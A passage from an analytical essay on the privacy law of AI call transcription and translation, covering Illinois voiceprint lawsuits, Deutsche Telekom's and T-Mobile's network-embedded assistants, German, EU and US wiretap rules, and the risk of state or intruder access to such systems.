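| *Basich v. Microsoft* | Live transcription in Teams | Microsoft asked for dismissal in May 2026 |
| Suit against Walmart | Customer service line | Complaint filed in August 2026 |
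| Suit against Zoom | AI Companion, a meeting assistant | Reported in September 2026 |
| *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services* | Caller checks for a financial company | Defendants won on appeal in May 2026 |

The plaintiffs in the Zoom case also allege that the company shared the voiceprints (Richards, 2026, *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent*).

*Delgado* has gone furthest of the cases still running. Meta said it had only recordings of the plaintiff and had never used them to identify her. Judge Susan Illston, who also decided the ConverseNow case, held that this did not matter because the Act "applies if it could". Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* explains that the plaintiff had evidence of systems that could link recordings to accounts. The judge also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint exists only if the user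 has formally enrolled. She did not find that Meta had made voiceprints. *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that whether Meta's systems could identify people by voice remains disputed.

In September 2026 a federal judge dismissed a separate case against Meta under California law because the plaintiff had agreed to let Meta use his personal data when he opened his account, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*. A general clause like that should not satisfy the Illinois Act, which requires a specific notice about the voiceprint. Nor could it help a company against someone who never opened an account. Katelin Cruz says she had never agreed to Fireflies' terms when she joined an Illinois organisation's online meeting in November 2025, where another participant had turned on the company's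 software.

### Does "Speaker 1" have a voiceprint?

The complaint against Microsoft, as quoted by Cities 92.9, describes diarization as working out "who said what, when". According to UC Today, the plaintiffs say Teams measures the pitch, tone and timbre of each voice and creates speaker profiles. Microsoft replies that its "routine transcription functions" do not make voiceprints because they do not identify anyone personally (Adlin, 2026, *Microsoft Says Teams Info Not 'Voiceprint' Under BIPA*).

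The complaint in *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI Corp* (2025) goes too far when it alleges that telling speakers apart "necessarily" involves a template of each voice. If everyone joins from a separate laptop, software can label speakers by the account each sound comes from. When several people share a microphone, it has to compare their voices. A common method is to compute an embedding, a list of numbers representing the voice, for each piece of speech and group the similar ones. Speaker identification software stores the same kind of embedding, whether the transcript label is "Speaker 1" or "Katelin Cruz".

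Court rulings have given both sides arguments. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's Corporation* (2022), about an AI that took drive-through orders, a federal judge in Chicago held that pitch, accent or age alone is not a voiceprint, because none of them identifies a particular person. But he also thought a company could break the law by collecting a voiceprint that "merely could be used" to identify somebody. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states held that numerical descriptions of faces fell outside the Act because Meta could not identify people from them. Judge Illston treats *Zellmer* as the controlling test in *Delgado*, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026).

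The word "could" needs a limit. Anyone with free software can make a voiceprint from a voicemail message, so if the possibility were enough, every recording would be a voiceprint. In *Delgado v. Meta Platforms*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Meta argued that the ability to create identifying data from a recording does not turn the recording into a voiceprint. That is right for a plain recording, but it is a weaker defence for diarization, where the software may already have measured the voice.

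Whether an embedding could identify somebody also depends on the length of the sample and the number of candidates. Several minutes of speech from a meeting could be enough to pick one employee out of 50. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per comparison, the chance that at least one of the other 49 would also match is about 5%. The Act sets no error rate, so a court would need evidence about the accuracy of the vendor's real systems.

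A sensible test would be whether the vendor can connect the embedding to a person. If the software uses the embedding only to tell speakers apart in one meeting, keeps it separate from account names and deletes it at the end, the case looks more like *Zellmer*. If the vendor keeps it to recognise the same person next week, it is a voiceprint even without a name. Deletion is not a complete defence, because the Act forbids even capturing a voiceprint without a release. Judge Illston declined to say exactly when voice data becomes a voiceprint.

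### Calls that leave Illinois

A caller can lose a lawsuit even if software undoubtedly made a voiceprint. In *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services, Inc.*, people in Illinois telephoned John Hancock, a financial company in Massachusetts, and AT&T carried their calls to Amazon's servers in Virginia. Pindrop, a company in Georgia, sometimes checked the callers' voices for signs of fraud and returned a risk score between 1 and 100. Bibas (2024) ruled for Amazon because the relevant events had not happened "primarily and substantially" in Illinois.

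The federal appeals court in Philadelphia agreed in May 2026. It also upheld the dismissal of the claims against Pindrop under the Act's exemption for financial institutions, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Third Circuit affirms dismissal of BIPA claims against Amazon and Pindrop* (2026). Federal banking rules treat identity checks for financial transactions as closely related to banking, so a software company that performs them can qualify for the exemption.

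The location rule disadvantages callers, who cannot tell where a server is, and lets a company reduce its risk by processing calls in another state. Cruz's lawyers evidently anticipated this problem, since they stress in the complaint that the meeting's host was in Illinois and that Fireflies advertised jobs there. The legislature could solve the problem by making the speaker's location decisive.

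The Illinois Act also excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting, so Megan Lisota, whose federal claim against RingCentral failed, might have had trouble under it as well.

### Government bodies and their contractors

The Act exempts state and local agencies, so an Illinois sheriff can make voiceprints of prisoners without their written releases. It also exempts an agency's contractors "when working for" the agency. A vendor that checks prisoners' voices against their PINs for a county jail is therefore probably exempt too, even when it analyses the voice of a prisoner's mother answering the phone at home.

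In April 2026 an Illinois appeals court limited the biometric privacy exemption for government contractors to their government work. A contractor can also have private customers, but the exemption doesn't cover "private undertakings" outside its government duties, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Court Outlines Limits of Biometric Privacy Exemption* (2026). Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Chicago heard a similar case in February about whether a contractor is exempt simply because it was working for the government at the time.

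Under the Illinois court's reading, a vendor would probably need the callers' written releases to use a jail's voiceprints to develop a product for banks, but probably not to improve the jail's own system. It is less clear whether the vendor would need releases to develop a product for jails in other states, because the customers are public bodies but the work is outside the Illinois contract.

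## Deutsche Telekom and T-Mobile: AI built into the mobile network

The software in the Illinois lawsuits receives only the calls and meetings that a customer sends to it, whereas a mobile network carries all its customers' calls. In 2026 two large operators began putting speech software inside their networks. Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telephone company, announced an assistant that joins a conversation when a customer says "Hey Magenta". T-Mobile US, which Deutsche Telekom controls, is testing live translation. Both services are optional, and a customer who switches one on wants it to listen, but the other person on the call may not want that and may never have dealt with the operator.

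### What the operators offer

The Magenta AI Call Assistant can translate a call, summarise it and answer questions, such as which restaurants are nearby. Telekom presented it in March at the industry's trade fair in Barcelona and promised it to German customers during 2026 (Fulde, 2026, *Deutsche Telekom reimagines phone calls with AI embedded in the network*). In June, Deutsche Telekom's sign-up page, *A New Era of Voice*, still listed it as "coming soon", and there seems to be no report of a German launch by early December. Greek customers should get it at the end of the year (Koumpouras, 2026, *AI παντού λέει η Deutsche Telekom*).

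Telekom already sells businesses a similar service, Voice AI Notes Mobile, which has come with two of its business plans since 5 October, according to Deutsche Telekom (2026). It records a call, transcribes it and sends the customer a written summary with tasks and appointments. From 2027, the results will be able to trigger other software, for example to open a service ticket. An earlier version for office telephone systems cost €1.95 a month per number, according to Morawietz in *AI secretary for meeting notes*.

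T-Mobile's Live Translation covers more than 80 languages but does not work on emergency calls. T-Mobile's head of technology, Saw (2026), announced in *T‑Mobile Live Translation and the Rise of Intelligent Connectivity* that the test began on 21 May. In *America's Best Network Unleashes Another World First* (2026), T-Mobile promised a commercial launch by the end of the year, but in late November its product page, *America's Best Network speaks your language*, still described a beta.

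| | Magenta AI Call Assistant | Voice AI Notes Mobile | Live Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it starts | "Hey Magenta" | "Hey Magenta" or #24 | \*87\* |
| What the other person is told | A notice that the assistant is active | An audible announcement | A voice confirmation, though perhaps only the customer hears it |
| What the operator keeps | Summaries, in the customer's app | Recording, transcript and summary, until it sends the summary | No recordings or transcripts |
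| Outside suppliers | ElevenLabs, Radisys | Mistral AI, AudioCodes | "A few", unnamed |
| Status in early December 2026 | Apparently not yet launched in Germany | On sale | Beta |

The entries on storage are the operators' own promises. No outside audit of any of the three services seems to have appeared.

### Where the audio goes

4G and 5G calls travel as data through a part of the network called the IP Multimedia Subsystem (IMS). Saw told Fierce Network that T-Mobile had "infused directly an AI agent" into its IMS (*T-Mobile is trying to make voice calling cool again*). T-Mobile has not published the design, but TeckNexus infers that a server in the path of the call diverts the audio to computers running the models (*T-Mobile 5G AI Translation*). That is probably right, because Vodafone and Ericsson used an application server and an AI platform when they tested live translation in a mobile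 network in September (Hüber, *Im Mobilfunknetz*).

On this design, a translated call would go through four steps:

1. The customer dials \*87\*. Key presses normally cross a modern network as coded signals, so the network can recognise them without analysing any speech.
2. A server reroutes both sides of the conversation through the translation system.
3. One or more models recognise the words and translate them.
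4. A synthetic voice speaks the translation to the other person.

T-Mobile runs the models partly at its own sites near customers and partly in what Saw calls a "distributed cloud". It can replace one supplier's model with another's whenever a better one appears, but a customer cannot find out which companies' software processed a particular call.

Among the suppliers Telekom names, Radisys connected the call assistant to the network, and ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, supplies the voice agents. ElevenLabs describes the agents as embedded in Telekom's network infrastructure, but this does not establish whether ElevenLabs' staff or servers can access the audio. For the business service, Telekom runs Mistral's model in its own cloud, so Mistral need not receive any call content. Under California's capability test, a supplier in Mistral's position would have a much better defence than Google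 had. OpenAI may also be involved, since its partnership with Telekom now includes "embedding AI in live calls", according to de Looper (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom scales OpenAI across its network*.

"We don't listen to customers' calls," Saw said in an interview quoted in a MacRumors forum thread, *T-Mobile Launches Beta for Free Real-Time Call Translation on Any Phone*, adding that T-Mobile had tuned the models on millions of internal test calls. But T-Mobile changed its privacy notice to say that it may collect "your call data" when a customer uses Live Translation (toolongdidntread, *T-Mobile Privacy Notice*, 2026). ConductAtlas (2026) dates the change to late April. "Call data" may mean only the numbers and times, which would fit the promise not to keep recordings, but T-Mobile could have reassured people by saying so.

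### How a network hears "Hey Magenta"

Fulde writes that without activation "no conversation content is stored or analyzed". But the customer activates the assistant by saying a phrase, so some system has to recognise that phrase before the assistant is active.

When somebody says "Hey Siri", a small program on the iPhone recognises it. Telekom's assistant needs no app, and ElevenLabs says it works on old landline telephones, which cannot run such a program. The detector must therefore be in the network. Telekom has not explained how it works, so what follows is inference. The most likely design is a small program that receives the audio from the start of every call an enrolled customer makes, holds a second or two of sound, checks it for the wake phrase and discards it, with no need to transcribe anything.

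With that design, Telekom's statement is true only if checking sound for two words does not count as analysing content. An engineer might well say it does not, since the program detects only whether somebody said the phrase. A lawyer could answer that a program cannot pick out "Hey Magenta" without processing all the words around it. Telekom could have avoided the difficulty by using a key code alone, as T-Mobile does in its beta.

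Telekom has not said publicly whether the detector runs only on the lines of customers who have opted in, or whether it listens only to the customer's side of a call. Listening to one side is possible because a mobile network carries each person's voice as a separate stream. However, *Deutsche Telekom Aktie*, a German report, says that both the caller and the person called will be able to put questions to the assistant. If either can also wake it, the detector has to listen to both.

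Detectors also make mistakes. Suppose a million customers enrol, each makes 146 minutes of calls a month (the British average), and the detector wrongly hears the phrase once in every 1,000 hours:

1,000,000 × 146 / 60 = 2.43 million hours

2.43 million / 1,000 = about 2,400 false activations a month

The error rate is an assumption. The notice to everyone on the call would at least expose these mistakes, which is a good reason to make it audible.

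Deutsche Telekom's factsheet *Reinventing the Call Experience* says the assistant will also detect deepfakes during a call, which is harder to reconcile with the promise. A man who believes his daughter is asking for money has no reason to say "Hey Magenta". To protect him, the software would have to examine the caller's voice without a spoken command, and the caller might really be his daughter. Telekom could require him to switch the check on in advance, but the caller would still not have agreed to it.

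### The call in Germany

Suppose a tenant who speaks Turkish calls her landlord about a leak and turns on translation two minutes into the call. She has signed up for the service, and he uses another operator.

German law protects the landlord's side of the call from the tenant's operator as well as from the state. Article 10 of the constitution guarantees the secrecy of telecommunications, and section 3 of the telecommunications privacy act, the TDDDG, forbids operators to learn more about a call than is necessary to provide the service or protect their systems. The German statute includes this necessity requirement explicitly, whereas in California Judge Lin refused to read one into the exemption for telephone companies. Telekom can argue that translation is part of the service the tenant ordered, but it could hardly say the same about checking the landlord's speech for a wake phrase.

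The tenant's agreement does not cover him. In 1992 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that a victim's consent to the tracing of harassing calls did not lift the caller's protection, so the state-run telephone operator needed a law that allowed tracing. Article 5 of the ePrivacy Directive also requires the other party's consent, because he is a user even though he has no contract with Telekom. The article allows technical storage that is necessary to convey a communication. A buffer that keeps the sound from breaking up fits that description, but one used to detect "Hey Magenta" does not clearly fit.

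Under Section 201 of the German criminal code, recording somebody's private speech without authority is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. Live translation may fall outside this rule if the system holds the sound for only a moment. Voice AI Notes Mobile makes a recording, so a business customer who uses it needs the other person's consent.

If the landlord hears a clear announcement and keeps talking about the leak, he has probably consented under the criminal code. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose definition of consent also governs the ePrivacy Directive, requires a statement or a clear affirmative act and does not accept silence. Telekom can argue that continuing the call is such an act, but a landlord with a flooded flat may feel he has little choice. Asking him to press a key or say yes would remove most of the doubt. Telekom promises to notify him,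 but it has not said whether he can refuse and stay on the call. heise online's *Telekom and ElevenLabs* recalls the protests when Meta put a chatbot into WhatsApp, where another participant can at least keep it out of the chat.

European law treats the landlord's voice separately from his words. Article 9 of the GDPR generally bans using biometric data to identify a person uniquely, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Voice AI Notes Mobile "identifies the call participants", but it could do so from their telephone numbers, without voiceprints. If Telekom stored voiceprints to recognise callers, it would need the landlord's explicit consent or another exception.

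The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and to mark synthetic speech as artificial. Its ban on live biometric identification by the police covers only publicly accessible physical places, so it doesn't cover telephone calls. Searching calls for a suspect's voice would count as a high-risk use, and the police would need official authorisation to search recordings this way. The Act doesn't apply to national security.

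The Federal Commissioner for Data Protection handles complaints about telecommunications contracts, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Data Privacy Information*, a notice for the sign-up page. The commissioner does not seem to have published a decision on either of Telekom's services.

### The same call in the United States

If the tenant lives in Ohio and dials \*87\*, her consent is enough under the federal Wiretap Act, so T-Mobile would not have to tell the landlord anything. Even a wake phrase would cause little legal trouble on her line if she had agreed to it when she signed up. Broadband Breakfast's *T-Mobile Launches AI-Powered Live Translate Built Into Calls* (2026) reports that T-Mobile's chief executive advertised one in February, "Hey T-Mobile, translate". If the company listened for it on the lines of people who had not signed up, it would have to rely on the ordinary-course exception,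 which protected RingCentral.

In California, T-Mobile could invoke the telephone company exemption that covers Verizon. It also has a practical defence, because nobody can use live translation secretly. The landlord hears a synthetic voice speaking to him and can hang up. He has no way to notice a summary that arrives after the call, so the announcement matters more for Telekom's business service than for T-Mobile's.

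The landlord's voice may be a bigger risk for T-Mobile than his words. In an earlier version of the page, T-Mobile promised a translation "in the voice of the person you're speaking with". To imitate the landlord, the software has to measure the features that distinguish his voice. He has signed nothing, so in Illinois he could argue that T-Mobile took his voiceprint without a written release. T-Mobile could reply that it uses the measurements only to produce speech and deletes them when the call ends. Judge Illston's ruling against Meta suggests that a court would ask whether the system could identify him. His argument would be weaker under the GDPR, because Article 9 covers biometric data only when it is processed to identify someone, and the software processes his to imitate him.

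A single call can also involve both legal systems. Live Translation works for customers travelling in more than 85 countries, so an American tourist in Munich can dial \*87\* during a call to a local hotel. The home operator usually handles voice service for customers abroad, so the receptionist's German would probably go through T-Mobile's system. The tourist's consent satisfies American law. German law gives the receptionist her own right to confidentiality, but she would struggle to enforce it against an operator in Washington state with no customers in Germany.

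American critics have focused on trust and evidence. BGR's *T-Mobile Just Released Its Network-Based Live Translation Beta* complained that the product page did not mention privacy and suggested using the service for hotel bookings rather than sensitive calls. Business of Tech (2026), which advises IT firms, saw a problem in T-Mobile's promise to store nothing, because if the translation is wrong, nobody can check later what the speaker said, and T-Mobile does not guarantee accuracy. Transcription software often gets names and negatives wrong, so this is a serious objection for a call about a lease or a prescription. A short-lived recording on the customer's own phone might be a reasonable compromise if the other person agrees.

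### Translation on the telephone itself

Much of the legal difficulty disappears if the AI runs on the phone instead of in the network. Apple, Google and Samsung all offer live translation of calls, and BGR reports that most of these tools run on the handset. Google's Pixel 10 produces a voice similar to the user's. When the phone does the translation, the operator carries the call without analysing what is said. The ePrivacy rule binds people other than the users, so it prohibits much less in this case, although secretly recording the landlord would still be a crime in Germany.

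Companies can still move the data off the phone afterwards. Google deletes the recordings from two of its other call features after 48 hours, but if a user chooses to share them, they go to Google's servers, according to Google's *Learn how Hold for Me & Direct My Call keeps your data secure*.

The drawback of translating calls on the phone itself is the price of the phone. Apple's version needs an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, while T-Mobile's works on a flip phone. The people who would gain most speak little English and cannot afford an expensive phone. T-Mobile says that 60 million Americans live in multilingual households, but the Pew Research study it links to is about multigenerational households. The need is still real, and it is the best argument for translating calls in the network.

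To get transcripts from handsets, an agency has to break into them one at a time or persuade Apple, Google or Samsung to change the software. With a network service, one change at the operator could affect every customer.

### Russia and South Korea

Russian operators already offer call analysis to ordinary customers. MTS records calls, Beeline provides transcripts and summaries, and T2 gives all its subscribers a free assistant that answers calls for them. By default, recordings are not kept or analysed "at the user level", according to Российская газета's *Операторы внедряют нейросети для анализа разговоров абонентов* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper. A security specialist quoted there thinks leaks are more likely to come from a customer's hacked account than from the operator.

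The words "at the user level" leave out the state. In Russia, a customer's choice to switch on an AI service has very little effect on what the state can hear. A 2016 law requires operators to keep the contents of calls for up to six months. The security service also has equipment in the networks that lets it intercept calls without showing the operator a court order. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that this arrangement violated the right to private life, largely because it was so easy to abuse. Russia has since left the court's jurisdiction.

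South Korea has more experience regulating such services. SK Telecom, the largest operator, has offered call summaries through its app since 2023. In 2024 the country's privacy regulator told it to keep logs of who accessed the system that stored the transcripts. Without such logs, a company cannot tell whether an employee has been reading customers' calls. A rival, LG Uplus, advertised its service as running on the phone, but call summaries were also kept on a server. In December 2025 it disclosed that a server error had shown 36 customers' call details, including summaries, to 101 other users.

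### Can a state borrow the operator's model?

An operator that can transcribe a call for a customer could also transcribe it for the police. The closest American precedent is *The Company v. United States* (2003), a dispute over in-car microphones. The FBI wanted to listen to people in a car fitted with an emergency assistance system. The system's feature for finding stolen cars let the company open a line and hear what was happening inside. The company obeyed one court order and then objected to others.

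The federal appeals court for the western states accepted that the law could require such a company to help. The Wiretap Act requires providers, landlords and other people to give the assistance necessary for an interception, "with a minimum of interference" to the service. The company won because the FBI's listening disabled the system, so a driver who pressed the emergency button would not have got the usual help. Judge Tallman, dissenting, thought "minimum" meant as little interference as the interception allowed, even if that was a lot.

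The ruling would do little for T-Mobile or its customers. The company in that case won on a ground that would not apply here, because a network can copy a call to a speech model while the conversation continues normally.

T-Mobile would have a better argument from the word "necessary". Under the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994, American telephone companies must build their networks so that they can isolate a customer's calls and deliver them to an agency that has a court order or other lawful authority. Once the agency has the audio, it can transcribe it with free software, so the interception does not require the operator's model. The same reasoning applies to Section 702 directives, which also require only the assistance necessary for the acquisition. The 2024 law widened the group of companies that can receive a directive but did not change that limit.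 CALEA also does not let agencies dictate the design of a network, and it exempts "information services", a category that may well include translation.

The government could try the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders in support of their other powers. In *New York Telephone*, the 1977 pen register case, the Supreme Court used it to make the company help the FBI install the device, partly because the company already used such devices itself and helping was no great burden. A prosecutor could say the same about a translation model that runs all day for customers. In 2016 Apple objected to writing new software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, and the government dropped the case after getting into the phone another way. An operator asked to switch on an existing feature would have a weaker objection.

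Police hardly need the operator's model to monitor one suspect, though. It would be far more useful for finding a person whose number they don't know. A detector for "Hey Magenta" could in principle be set to detect another phrase, or a model that measures voices could be used to search every line for one voice. The Wiretap Act does not allow this. Even when a suspect keeps changing telephones, agents must know which one he is using before they start listening, and software that searched everybody's calls for him would intercept everybody else's too. German surveillance orders must likewise identify the line or device and, as far as possible, the person. These are good legal limits, but operators with such services can no longer add that their networks have no means of understanding speech.

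If an operator keeps a transcript, American police can ask for it with a warrant, without meeting the stricter requirements for a wiretap. Telekom promises to delete the recording, transcript and summary after sending the summary to the customer, which would protect customers from the police as well as from hackers. A copy of the summary remains on the customer's phone, where the police may find it if they seize and search the device.

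### When somebody else uses the wiretap system

An intruder who gets control of an interception system can use it too. In 2004 and 2005, unknown attackers altered the software in Vodafone's Greek network and switched on interception functions that its Ericsson exchanges contained for the police but that Vodafone had not been using. They copied the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister, to a set of prepaid mobiles.

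In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had entered the networks of several telephone companies. The White House later counted at least nine. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the hackers had stolen many customers' call records, obtained the private communications of a small number of people in politics and government, and copied information subject to court-ordered surveillance requests. T-Mobile said it had stopped attackers who came in through another operator's network, and that they had not reached its customers' calls.

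In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA requires operators to secure their networks against such intrusions. Under new leadership, the FCC withdrew the ruling that November, arguing that the agency had misread the law and that cooperation with the companies was working better. CALEA still contains one useful safeguard, which requires an operator to ensure that nobody can activate an interception on its premises without both lawful authority and the deliberate action of one of its employees.

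A translation service, by contrast, has to start automatically whenever a customer dials a code or says a phrase. If intruders learned to trigger the service themselves and suppress the announcement, they could receive a translated transcript instead of hours of foreign speech. Whether they could do this depends on security arrangements that neither operator has published. Deleting recordings would limit what they could steal from past calls, but it would not stop them from listening to future calls.
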